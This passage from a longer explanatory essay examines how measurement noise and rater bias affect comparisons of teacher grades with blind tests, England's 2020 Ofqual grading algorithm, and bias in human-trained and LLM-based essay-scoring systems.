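Teachers seemed to underrate Black students before the correction, but after it they seemed to rate Black students more highly than White classmates of equal tested achievement.

Zhu also simulated teachers who rated all students only on their actual skill. With the amount of noise reported for the state's maths tests, the usual comparison made these teachers look 5.7 percentage points less likely to call a Black student proficient. With less than half as much noise, the false gap was still 1.4 points. The simulation left out the grouping of students into classes, which affects the size of the false gap, so 5.7 points is not an estimate for real schools. Using a second noisy test to correct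 for the noise removed almost all of the false gap.

A correction can shrink a gap without reversing it. Zhu cites a Brazilian study by Botelho and colleagues in which the correction halved the gap, but Black students' marks were still lower.

### More generous grades in Germany

*Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) uses national surveys of students in Germany in grades 4 and 9 between 2008 and 2018. The samples included 92,937 students for German and 81,022 for maths. About a quarter were classed as an ethnic minority, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born abroad. The people who marked the survey tests had no information about the students or their schools, and the results did not affect school grades.

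Their main method takes the average gap between minority and majority students on the blind test and subtracts the gap in teachers' grades, rather than comparing students with the same score. In German, minority students were 0.62 standard deviations behind on the test but 0.36 behind in grades, a difference of 0.26. In maths, the difference was 0.20. These differences correspond to about 0.2 of a grade on Germany's six-grade scale.

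Noise in individual scores cancels out in these averages, so this method avoids the false gap in the example. But Bredtmann and colleagues also rescaled grades and test scores to a standard deviation of 1, which can create a different false gap. Suppose the groups differ by 10 points in skill, and skill has a standard deviation of 15. On a perfect test the gap is 10/15, or 0.67 standard deviations. If teachers' grades are fair but have a reliability of only 0.64, noise raises their standard deviation to 18.75, and the gap becomes 10/18.75, or 0.53. The teachers would look generous to the lower-scoring group by about 0.13 standard deviations, only because their grades were noisier than the test.

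Noise could explain the whole German result only if grades were about a third as reliable as the test. It could more plausibly explain part of the result. Bredtmann and colleagues also made an estimate that avoids the rescaling problem by comparing classmates and using a second test as an instrument, as Zhu did. In this estimate, minority students' grades in German were 0.10 standard deviations higher than those of comparable majority students. This supports the conclusion that teachers were more generous to minority students, but suggests a smaller effect within classes.

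About half of the main result arose because minority students were more often in classes where teachers graded everyone leniently. The effect appeared only in classes with an above-average share of minority students, and likewise only in those with below-average test results. A teacher who grades students partly by comparing them with their classmates could produce this pattern without considering anyone's origin.

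When Bredtmann and colleagues compared students with the same teacher, a difference of about half the original size remained. They examined several explanations:

- **Language.** A test written in German could understate what minority students know. But the researchers found a similar difference for English as a school subject, where the test was in English. The difference was smaller among minority students who spoke only German at home, so language probably explains some of it.
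- **Allowance for disadvantage.** Majority students whose parents had little education also got better grades than their test results suggested, by 0.17 standard deviations in German and 0.15 in maths. This fits teachers who make allowances for a difficult start.
- **Lower demands.** In German, the difference was 0.32 standard deviations among teachers who said they demanded much less from weak students and 0.18 among those who said they rarely or never did so. In maths, there was no statistically significant difference between these teachers.

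### England's results depend on the subject

English students normally take national exams called GCSEs at 16, which outside markers grade without knowing who the students are. When the 2020 exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, schools had to state the grade each student would most likely have achieved in the exam. *Teacher Grade Predictions for Ethnic Minority Groups* (Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe, 2023) compares these predictions with the exam grades of the previous year's students. The table shows each group's average lead over White British students on a scale from 1 to 9, with a minus sign where the group was behind.

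| Group | Maths exam, 2019 | Maths prediction, 2020 | English exam, 2019 | English prediction, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani and Bangladeshi | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Indian | 1.22 | 1.31 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Black African | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Black Caribbean | −0.88 | −0.69 | −0.42 | −0.35 |

In maths, every minority group in the table did better relative to White British students under teachers' predictions than under blind marking. In English, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Black African students did worse. The changes in English for Indian and Black Caribbean students were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Earlier studies of younger children in England also found that teachers tended to rate minority students below their exam results in English, but not in maths.

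The comparison involves different students, so the groups themselves may have changed. Such a change doesn't easily explain the fall for Black African students, because those in the 2020 group had done slightly better in English at age 11 than those in the 2019 group.

Another possible cause is that teachers' predictions were higher and closer together than exam grades. Students near the top had little room to rise, which limits the gains of groups with high average grades. The spread of English grades shrank by about 4%. Shrinking every gap by 4% would reduce the Indian lead of 0.99 by 0.04, which is the entire change for that group, but it would explain less than 0.02 of the 0.11 fall for Black African students. Burn and colleagues also conclude that the upper limit on grades explains only part of the pattern.

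There is no single answer to whether English teachers favour minority students. In *Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues compared students on either side of a grade boundary and found a bias towards white and female students.

### What a reversed gap can mean

Correcting for noise doesn't make the test fair, because systematic error remains. Suppose the test understates one group's skill by 3 points. Even after a perfect correction for noise, a teacher who marks everyone accurately will seem to give that group 3 points too many. The result would be the same if the test were fair and the teacher added 3 points to the group's marks.

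Some teachers may add those points to make up for hardship, or because they worry about appearing prejudiced. Others may expect less of the group and be impressed by work they would consider ordinary from other students. Low expectations can harm students even when they raise marks, because a teacher may set easier work and students may stop aiming higher.

Zhu tried to distinguish between these explanations in North Carolina. Earlier research had found that Black teachers expected more of Black students than White teachers did, so if low expectations explained the favourable ratings, the effect should have been smaller among Black teachers. After the correction, the two groups of teachers showed no clear difference. If teachers were making allowances for hardship, they should have rated poor students above classmates of the same race with the same test results, but they rated them lower.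 Black students also got relatively less favourable ratings in counties with a larger income gap between Black and White families, the opposite of what either explanation predicts.

Zhu concludes that the most likely remaining explanations are a test biased against Black students and teachers' wish to give socially acceptable answers, but her data can't separate the two. These checks are indirect, and there may be more than one cause. In Germany, by contrast, teachers were also generous to majority students from less educated families, so similar gaps in the two countries may have different causes.

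Having other teachers mark the same classwork without names would help explain the gap. If the gap disappeared, the class teachers' knowledge of the students would be the likely cause. If it remained, the test and the classwork might measure different skills, or measure one group less well.

If students with generous marks go on to succeed, their success is not independent evidence that the marks were right and the test was wrong, because it can be partly a result of the marks. In her study of French middle schools, *Boys Lag Behind* (2016), Camille Terrier compared blind and non-blind scores and found that teachers favoured girls. Boys then made less progress, and she attributes 21% of boys' falling behind in maths to biased grading. Girls who benefited from the bias in maths were more likely to choose a science track. IZA World of Labor (2025) reports that, in some studies, biased assessments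 also affected students' choice of degree.

### Marks and test scores as features

These studies show how errors could enter an admission decision or a predicted grade, but not how much the errors would change it, because none of the studies used the marks or scores as inputs to an algorithm.

As in Khani and Liang's work, noise can favour the lower-scoring group when an algorithm doesn't know each student's group. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, if the groups are equal in size and spread, its predictions for students who score 55 will be 1 point too low on average for group A and 1 point too high for group B. But if the test also understated group B's skill by 2.5 points, the two errors would cancel out, and if it understated it by more, the algorithm would underrate group B. A developer who knows only the test's reliability can't tell which group the score favours.

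Adding teachers' judgements to a model can improve its predictions. Aucejo, Karci and Ugalde Araya (2026) found that teachers' ratings of students predicted later maths achievement about as well as sex, race, special education, economic disadvantage and English learner status combined. However, the ratings differed from test-based levels more for Black students than for others. How an algorithm treats such disagreements will depend on the label it is trained to predict.

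Suppose the test understates one group's skill by 4 points every year, while teachers mark everyone correctly. An algorithm that knows students' groups and learns to predict next year's test scores will subtract 4 points from what the group's marks suggest. If it learns to predict next year's marks instead, it will add 4 points to what the group's test scores suggest. Each version will look accurate when a developer checks it against the scores or marks it learned to predict, but only the second will estimate the students' skill correctly. If the test were fair and teachers marked the group 4 points too generously, the first version would be correct.

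If an algorithm compares German students' grades across schools, it will favour students from leniently graded classes. Giving the algorithm each class's average blind test score could reduce this effect, but would not remove the difference between students of the same teacher.

Track recommendations are particularly risky training labels. If the French results hold in real schools, an algorithm trained on recommendations could learn to rate North African students lower than others with the same marks. It could do this even without data on students' origin, if their names, neighbourhoods or schools revealed it. Marking the essays blind would not help, because the bias is in the recommendations.

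## England's 2020 grading algorithm

English students take A-level exams at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* to E, with U for ungraded, and most university offers depend on them. The government cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020. Ministers wanted that year's grades to follow a similar pattern to earlier years, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find a way to produce them.

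Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on results day, describes the method. Schools predicted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students who had been given the same grade. Ofqual asked for ranks because people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

The teachers' grades were much higher than past results, with 37.7% of A-level entries at A or A*, compared with 25.2% in the 2019 exams. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Schools also seemed to differ in how optimistic they were. Ofqual therefore used teachers' rankings of students for everyone, but used their grades only for the smaller groups.

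### The calculation for a class of 20

Suppose a school has 20 students taking an A-level subject this year and had 60 over the previous three years. Ofqual first worked out what share of the class should get each grade or better:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (expected share now − expected share then)

The past share comes from the school's own results in the subject. The expected shares adjust for the 2020 class being stronger or weaker than earlier ones. Ofqual divided students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE grade and looked up how students in each band had done in the subject. In Ofqual's worked example, 79% of students in the top band got at least an A, compared with 7% in the fifth band. Averaging these rates over the school's past students gives the expected share for past years, and averaging them over its 2020 students gives the expected share for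 2020.

The match rate is the share of past students or of present students whose GCSE results Ofqual could find, whichever share is lower. Here it is 0.9, because two of this year's 20 students have no GCSE record. The last two columns of the table show the number of students with each grade or better.

| Grade or better | Past share | Expected then | Expected now | Predicted share | Students, calculated | Students, teacher |
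|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5.0% | 6% | 8% | 6.8% | 1 | 2 |
| A | 20.0% | 22% | 27% | 24.5% | 5 | 7 |
| B | 45.0% | 46% | 52% | 50.4% | 10 | 12 |
| C | 75.0% | 71% | 77% | 80.4% | 16 | 18 |
| D | 90.0% | 88% | 92% | 93.6% | 19 | 20 |
| E | 98.3% | 97% | 98% | 99.2% | 20 | 20 |

Ofqual then assigned grades in the order of the teacher's ranking. The first student gets an A*, the next four get an A, and so on. Eight of the 20 get one grade lower than their teacher gave them, including the sixth and seventh, who drop from A to B. The teacher's grades don't affect this result, so the calculated grades would have been the same if the teacher had given everyone an A* and kept the same ranking.

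A last step kept national results in line with predictions. Each student got an artificial mark based on their position within the grade. An A ran from 500 to 600, and the fifth student in the example would get 511, because the prediction only just allowed for a fifth A. If Ofqual raised the national cut-off for an A to 515, this student would get a B.

### The exception for small groups

A school's past results are a poor guide to the results of a few students. Suppose every student has a 25% chance of an A or A*, independently of the others. If a school has 60 past students and 20 this year, the difference between the two groups' shares of those grades has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points from chance alone. With nine past students and three this year, it is 29 points.

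This uncertainty depends on the sizes of both groups, so Ofqual combined them in a *harmonic mean*, an average that stays low if either number is low:

H = 2 ÷ (1/students this year + 1/past students)

If H was below 5, students kept their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only its own calculation. In between, Ofqual blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H)/10. Students also kept their teachers' grades if their school had never entered anyone for the subject.

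The next table applies the rule to groups that have been the same size for four years. In each group, teachers put 35% of students at A or A* and the calculation predicts 24.5%, as in the class of 20. The last column shows the result before rounding to whole students.

| Students a year | H | Weight on teachers' grades | Share given A or A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 100% | 35.0% |
| 6 | 9 | 60% | 30.8% |
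| 9 | 13.5 | 15% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 15 | 0% | 24.5% |

Teachers' grades are equally optimistic in all four groups, but the algorithm corrects for this only in the large ones. The real results show the same effect. The table below gives the share of schools where only teachers' grades counted and the share where only the calculation counted, for five subjects. It also shows how far the percentage of students with an A or A* exceeded Ofqual's national prediction.

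| Subject | Teachers' grades alone | Calculation alone | A or A*, above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72% | 3% | 19.7 points |
| German | 70% | 2% | 15.8 points |
| Music | 69% | 3% | 17.5 points |
| Maths | 9% | 71% | 0.4 points |
| Psychology | 8% | 71% | 0.5 points |

Ofqual had expected something like this. It could have kept the national totals fixed by lowering grades in large groups to offset the generous grades in small ones, but it decided that this would be unfair to students in large groups. Those students still had to compete with students in small groups for university places.

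The share of A and A* grades rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent (fee-paying) schools, and from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain much of this difference, but the figures don't separate their effect from changes in the students. Teachers at independent schools may also have been slightly more generous. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) later found that the teachers' own grades had risen a little more at independent schools than elsewhere, and a little less at sixth-form colleges.

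### Who had good information behind their grade?

A school's past results predict the overall spread of grades fairly well when the group is large and the school's results are stable. But they are only a proxy for what the current students know, and they can be badly wrong about individuals. A student's own work could affect the calculated grade only through the teacher's ranking.

The problem was worst for strong students at schools with weak results. In a class of 20, the top student could get an A* only if the algorithm predicted that at least 2.5% of the class (half a student) would get one. If nobody at the school had earned an A* in three years, and the 2020 class was only slightly stronger, the prediction might be 1.8%. The top student would then get an A at most, however good their work was, unless the national cut-off moved in their favour. Schools that had recently improved had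 a similar problem. In a guide for schools, Ofqual (2020) explained that it would ignore trends in a school's results because they rarely lasted.

In small groups, students received grades from teachers who knew their work. These grades reflected more information about each student than those in large groups, but they were systematically too high. Inaccurate grading could therefore benefit students in small groups and harm strong students in large ones.

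Ofqual tested the calculation by comparing its grades for 2019 with students' actual exam results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the calculated grade was within one grade of the real one for more than 90% of students, excluding groups of fewer than 10. A difference of one grade can still lose a student a university place. The test also assumed that schools had ranked everyone correctly. If a teacher ranks Black students below equally good White classmates, the calculation keeps the error because it never changes the order within a school.

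### Lowered grades and the reversal

Ofqual lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised 2.2%. Overall results were still higher than in 2019, with 27.6% of the calculated grades at A or A*.

Scotland had already abandoned a similar process. Tes reported that when the authorities adjusted teachers' estimates, the pass rate in Highers, the exams for university entry, fell by 15.2 percentage points among the poorest pupils and 6.9 among the least disadvantaged. The Scottish government then withdrew all the lowered grades.

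The differences in England were smaller. According to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020), the share of students with a C or better fell by 10.4 percentage points among those from poorer backgrounds, 9.5 in the middle group and 8.3 among the better-off. But Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the calculation removed more A and A* grades from better-off students than from poorer ones.

Neither pattern by itself shows that the algorithm was biased. Only students whose teachers gave them at least a C could fall below a C, and those near that boundary were most at risk. Poorer students get lower grades on average, so more of them are near it, while more better-off students are near the boundary for an A. The size of the drop also depends on how generous the teachers had been. If they had overrated poorer students more, an accurate correction would lower those students' grades more.

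This did little to calm the public, and the government backed down later in August (Schools Week's *Exams 2020*, 2020). Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one. Most got their teacher's grade, so the main question became whether teachers had judged all groups equally well.

### Comparing 2020 with earlier years

Ofqual checked whether the gaps between groups of students had changed since the 2018 and 2019 exams. In its results-day report, it examined gaps in the calculated grades by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, free school meals (which children from low-income families can get) and neighbourhood deprivation. It also used a statistical model to adjust for GCSE results and the other characteristics. The changes were similar to those between two ordinary years. For example, the share of A and A* grades rose from 24.7% to 25.5%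 among White students and from 16.4% to 17.7% among Black students.

*Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020) gave a fuller analysis that also covered the teachers' grades and the final grades. Ofqual announced the results in *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020), concluding that no group had been systemically disadvantaged because of a protected characteristic (such as sex or ethnicity) or family background. The gaps between groups would have stayed closer to their usual size under the calculated grades than they did under the final grades, but Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (2020) reports that the difference was small.

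Stratton and colleagues found that teachers' grades in 2020 were about half a grade higher than exam results in previous years, but that most differences between groups had barely changed. The main exception was the gap between boys and girls. At A-level, boys had previously done slightly better than girls after adjusting for earlier results and other characteristics, and this advantage shrank in 2020. The researchers thought this might be a real change or a small bias in favour of girls. In another Ofqual study, teachers said that boys were more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, which was hard to allow for in a predicted grade.

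These comparisons treat the earlier exams as the standard, but the exams may also have errors. If exams and teachers both underrated a group by a tenth of a grade, the gap would stay the same from year to year and the error would go undetected. A change in the gap could also mean that teachers had avoided an error in the exams.

The results-day analysis left out A-level maths. For each subject, it also left out schools that had not entered students in all three years, so it excluded groups that kept their teachers' grades because the school was new to the subject. It lacked ethnicity data for 16% of entries. Private schools don't have to report ethnicity or free-meal eligibility, so these data are poorly suited to showing whether small classes at those schools widened the gaps.

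### Students on either side of a grade boundary

*Systematic gaps in teacher judgement* (Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, 2025) examines teachers' grades without comparing them with exams. In the invented class, the teacher gave seven students an A or better. The seventh student got the lowest A and the eighth got the highest B, so the teacher presumably thought them almost equally good. If teachers set grade boundaries without regard to which students are next to them, women should be as common just below the boundaries as just above.

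The researchers compared such neighbours across all A-level subjects, schools and grade boundaries in England. They estimated

female = a + g × above + c × GCSE average

where "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men, "above" is 1 for the student just above the boundary and 0 for the one just below, and g is the difference between the two sides. They did the same for White students and for those eligible for free school meals. The comparison by sex used 161,982 observations.

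| Students | Just below | Just above | Difference in points | Adjusted for GCSE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 50.8% | 54.0% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| White | 62.8% | 64.7% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Eligible for free school meals | 19.4% | 17.7% | −1.7 | −0.9 |

These percentages give more weight to classes with a mix of students, so the free-meal figures are far above the 7% among all A-level students with data.

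The adjusted differences are small. Across 1,000 boundaries, a difference of 2.3 points means 23 more women just above a boundary than just below one. Swapping the grades of a woman just above and a man just below reduces that difference by two, so about 12 swaps would remove it.

### Are the neighbours really equal?

Teachers may put a boundary where they see a clear drop in quality. The student above it would then be better than the student below, and since girls tend to have higher grades, also more likely to be female. A fair teacher would produce a difference in this way. Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues tried several checks:

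- **Earlier grades.** Adjusting for the GCSE average lowered the difference for women from 3.2 to 2.3 points. In a smaller sample of students who had taken the same subject at GCSE, the researchers also adjusted for that grade. The differences were then 2.4 points for women, 1.3 for White students and −0.7 for those eligible for free meals. The last of these is no longer statistically significant.
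- **Similar chances.** Using the 2019 students, they estimated each 2020 student's probability of reaching the higher grade. They then narrowed the comparison to neighbours with increasingly similar probabilities, down to those between 45% and 55%.
- **Crowded grades.** If a class has only one A and one B, the two students may be far apart. With more students in each grade, neighbours should be closer in ability, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the more crowded boundaries.
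- **Younger students.** For the GCSE grades that teachers gave 16-year-olds in 2020, adjusted for tests at age 11, the difference was 1.4 points for girls, 1.0 for White students and −0.2 for those eligible for free meals.

The adjusted gaps probably still include some real differences in achievement, because GCSE grades are a noisy guide to how well someone would do two years later. Adjusting for a noisy score removes only part of a difference, as in the comparisons of teachers' marks with blind tests, so the true figures could be lower than 2.3, 1.2 and 0.9. The result for poorer students is the least certain. The abstract of the October 2025 version by Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues reports a bias towards students with higher incomes and towards women, whereas the May 2026 abstract mentions women and White students but not income.

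The method can also miss bias. If a teacher overrates every woman by the same amount, women will be too high throughout the ranking, but their share won't jump at the grade boundaries, so the study will find no difference. It detects only an additional push for students who are close to the next grade.

Such a push can affect where students go to university. Students just above a boundary were 2.1 percentage points more likely to get into a university than those just below, and 1.9 points more likely to get into their first choice. They were 3.8 points less likely to go to their insurance choice, a back-up university that usually asks for lower grades. If the whole 2.3-point difference was bias, it would have moved about one university place from a man to a woman for every 4,000 boundaries (12 exchanges per 1,000 boundaries, each changing the chance of a place by about 2 points).

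### How both conclusions can be right

A bias that affects only students near a grade boundary hardly changes a group's average. In a class of ten women and ten men with four grade boundaries, a difference of 2.3 points at each boundary would raise the women's average by about 0.005 of a grade and lower the men's by the same amount, widening the gap by 0.01. In Ofqual's data, women led men by 0.12 of a grade in 2018 and 0.15 in 2019, and everyone sat exams in both years. Because the gap can move by 0.03 with no change in how students are assessed, comparing years can't reveal a change of 0.01.

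Ofqual looked for differences, relative to exams, that were large enough to matter for a whole group, while Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues looked for any unequal treatment of students whom teachers had ranked next to each other. Their results for women are in the same direction. It is harder to tell whether their results for ethnicity agree, because teachers' GCSE predictions in 2020, compared with exam results, favoured some minority groups in maths but not in English.

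Nobody can check the 2020 grades against the exams they replaced because, as Stratton and colleagues point out, no student had both a teacher's grade and a result from that summer's exams. Students who were unhappy with their grade, or had none, could sit exams in the autumn, but those results are selective labels, meaning they exist only for students who chose to take the exams. Those students had also had several more months in which they could have revised or forgotten what they knew.

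## Essay-scoring software trained on human marks

Essay-scoring software analyzes students' writing, unlike England's 2020 algorithm, which graded students without using any of their work. The software usually learns to score essays from marks that people gave. If those people marked some writers too low, the software can learn to do the same.

### How a scoring engine is built

A testing company first collects essays and pays trained raters to score them with a rubric. Some or all of the essays get two raters so the company can check how well raters agree. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes the procedure for TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, in 2006 and 2007. At least two raters scored each essay from 1 to 5. If their scores were no more than a point apart, the essay received the average. Otherwise, a third rater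 scored it.

Developers then turn each essay into numbers and fit a model that predicts the raters' scores. The first such engine, Project Essay Grade (PEG), dates from 1966 and used features such as word counts and sentence length. Huang and Wilson (2025) report in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* that the current version combines more than 800 linguistic features with deep learning.

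Finally, the developers compare the engine's scores with human scores on essays that it did not learn from. The usual measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*:

kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from assigning the same scores to the essays at random. In Huang and Wilson's study of 541 essays by American children in grades 3 and 4, kappa was 0.91 between two human raters and 0.76 between the scoring software PEG and a human rater.

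Agreement between scoring software and human raters can sound like a better result than it is. Perelman (2024) quotes a 2012 University of Akron press release announcing that the two had achieved "virtually identical levels of accuracy", but agreement shows this only if the raters' scores are correct.

### What agreement can't reveal

Write T for the true quality of an essay, H for the human score and S for the engine's score:

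S − T = (S − H) + (H − T)

The first bracket is the error the engine adds, and the second is the raters' own error. Developers can calculate only the first, because the second depends on T, which nobody knows.

Suppose two groups of writers, A and B, both deserve an average of 4.0 on a six-point scale, but raters score group B 0.4 points too low.

| Scores from | Group A | Group B | Group B, compared with raters | Group B, compared with true quality |
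|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.0 | 3.6 | – | −0.4 |
| Engine that copies the raters | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Engine that adds an error | 4.0 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Accurate engine | 4.0 | 4.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

An auditor who compared the engines' scores with the raters' would catch the added error, but would also approve the engine that copied the raters and reject the accurate one, as in the example of under-recorded diagnoses.

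Raters usually don't know whose essay they are reading, unlike the teachers in the experiments with names. But the wording can reveal a writer's dialect or first language, and a rater may mark the essay down by more than the rubric allows. An engine trained on those marks can learn the same penalty. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained a model on human scores and found that its internal values contained some information about writers' demographic groups. If nothing in the text revealed the group, the engine could not limit the penalty to group B and would mark everyone slightly too low, as in the mammogram experiment with errors in a random third of the images.

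Scoring engines add errors of their own when they rely on features that usually accompany good writing but aren't part of it. *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012) describes a test from 2011, in which the reporter Scott Elliott submitted two essays to e-rater, the engine of the American testing organisation ETS. One was his best effort, and the other was nonsense in long paragraphs and bureaucratic vocabulary. E-rater gave the nonsense 6 out of 6 and the serious essay 5, while an English teacher gave the nonsense 1 and the serious essay "6+". Such errors will differ between groups if one group has had more coaching in how to use these features.

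### Two decades of e-rater

ETS first used e-rater commercially in 1999, for a business school admission test. In 2012 its researchers Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali compared e-rater with human raters on TOEFL and the GRE, a graduate school admission test. They found that the differences for ethnic, language and country groups were mostly small but "substantial enough that they should not be ignored" (quoted by Haswell and colleagues).

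The largest reported gap was for test-takers from mainland China. E-rater scored them 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did on one of the two GRE essays, according to TOEFL Resources, a test preparation site. That is enough to move a test-taker from the median to about the 73rd percentile. Their gap on TOEFL was 0.25 standard deviations. Korean test-takers also scored higher with e-rater than with human raters, but by a smaller margin.

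Bridgeman and colleagues noticed that e-rater tended to give generous scores to essays that were well organised but weak in grammar, and to essays slightly off the topic. Some Asian students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs. TOEFL Resources describes a lesson in which students learn to answer almost any question with an argument about health. A human rater is more likely to notice that such a paragraph doesn't fit the question, so the human raters were probably right in these cases.

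Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, left open whether e-rater, the raters or both were at fault for the differences in their scores. They found that e-rater adds up weighted features, while raters seem to apply conditional rules. If an essay deserves 6 for organisation and 2 for language, an engine that weights the two equally gives it 4, but a rater who never gives more than 3 to an essay with poor language gives it 3. Both would give 4 to an essay that deserves 4 for each. The engine will therefore give higher scores than the rater to any group whose essays tend to be well organised but ungrammatical, even though each applies the same rules to every group. Which score is right depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

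On the GRE, ETS used e-rater only as a *check score*. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes this as comparing e-rater's score with the human rater's. If the two are far apart, another person reads the essay. According to Ramineni and Williamson, this kept the gaps from harming anyone's result. The check can't correct an error that e-rater shares with the human rater, because the two scores will agree and the essay won't get another reading.

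### Do equally good writers get equal scores?

The simplest test of an engine compares its average score for each group with the human average. A stricter test compares the engine's scores for writers from different groups who received the same human score. Researchers used the same method to compare teachers' marks with blind tests. Here the engine takes the teacher's place and the human rater takes the test's, and the method has the same weakness. Suppose English learners' essays are really 5 points worse on average on PEG's 6-to-30 scale, and the human scores have a reliability of 0.9 within each group. An accurate engine will then seem to mark English learners (1 − 0.9) × 5 = 0.5 points too low.

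Huang and Wilson tested whether the scoring engine PEG made larger errors for English learners. Its total scores were on average 0.7 points further from the human score for English learners than for other children, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the human score. The test measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so it doesn't show whether PEG's scores were too low or too high.

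Kappa is a poor way to compare groups. With the best instructions, the language model GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.67 for English learners and 0.74 for other children, but its errors were no larger for English learners. Kappa discounts agreement that could occur by chance, so it is lower when a group's scores lie close together and even random scores would be nearly right.

Adjusting a scoring engine to match human scores can remove only the error the engine itself adds. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, found that adding AI-written essays to the training data can bring an engine's scores for racial groups closer to the raters' scores. If the raters are biased, a closer match to their scores is not an improvement.

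### Language models that never saw the raters' marks

A general-purpose language model can score an essay from the rubric alone. If it was never given the raters' marks, it can't have copied their errors, although it may have learned similar attitudes from other text. Giving it scored examples lets the raters' judgement influence its scores. In Huang and Wilson's study, five scored essays and a description of the children's age group raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.46 to 0.72.

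In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, according to The Hechinger Report. They gave it the human raters' scoring guide but no examples and no information about the students' race. On a scale from 1 to 6, the human average was 3.7 and GPT-4o's was 2.8. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a drop of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. The researchers could not explain the difference.

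I think much of the larger drop in Asian American students' scores under GPT-4o may come from a compressed scale. Humans gave 732 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave three essays a 6. Across the whole sample, the average score was 2.7 points above the minimum of 1 from humans and 1.8 points above it from GPT-4o, or two-thirds as much. For Asian American students, the figures were 3.3 and 2.2, which is also two-thirds. Shrinking every score this way would take the most points from the best writers, and Asian American students had the highest scores.

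Under uniform shrinkage, students with lower human scores should have lost fewer points than average. But a reader calculated in a comment below the article that GPT-4o's average was 73% of the human average for Black and Hispanic students and 77% for white students. Each group lost 0.9 points, which implies human averages of roughly 3.3 for Black and Hispanic students and 3.9 for white students. Uniform shrinkage would have lowered Black and Hispanic students' scores by about 0.8 points and white students' by about 1.0. The group that did worst relative to uniform shrinkage may therefore not be Asian Americans, though the figures are too rounded to be sure.

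The direction of the gap also varies by model, so a school can't assume that findings about one model hold for another. The Hechinger Report mentions an older scoring system, built on the language model BERT, that gave Asian Americans higher scores than humans did. In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), most of the language models had similar errors for Asian and other writers, with differences of up to 5% on two of the five types of essay.

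### First language and English-learner status

Huang and Wilson found that, after adjusting for the human score, the size of errors on total scores differed by English-learner status for all three language models they studied (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4). English-learner status accounted for only 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in error size, and noise in the human scores could have produced some of the difference.

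Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess from their essays whether each of 5,592 American students was a native English speaker. GPT-4o scored the same essays in a separate session. When it made a guess, it was right 82% of the time on average, which is worse than always answering "native", since 90% of the students were native speakers. On the one topic with many non-native writers, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

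Among students whose background GPT-4o identified correctly, its scores were 0.21 points further from the human scores for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the other students, its scores were 0.04 points closer to the human scores for non-native writers. Recognising a non-native writer may not be what causes the error, because the non-native writers GPT-4o recognised probably made more of the mistakes typical of second-language English, and essays with those mistakes may be harder to score.

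Gayed trained Gemma 3, a publicly available model, on 480 essays scored by human raters, then ran it on 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. The public data show only whether raters placed each essay in the low, middle or high band. Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gaps were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points in the low, middle and high bands, on a scale from 0 to 5. The mix of training essays didn't explain the gaps, since Korean and Spanish speakers had written about equally many, yet the model scored Korean speakers too low and Spanish speakers slightly too high.

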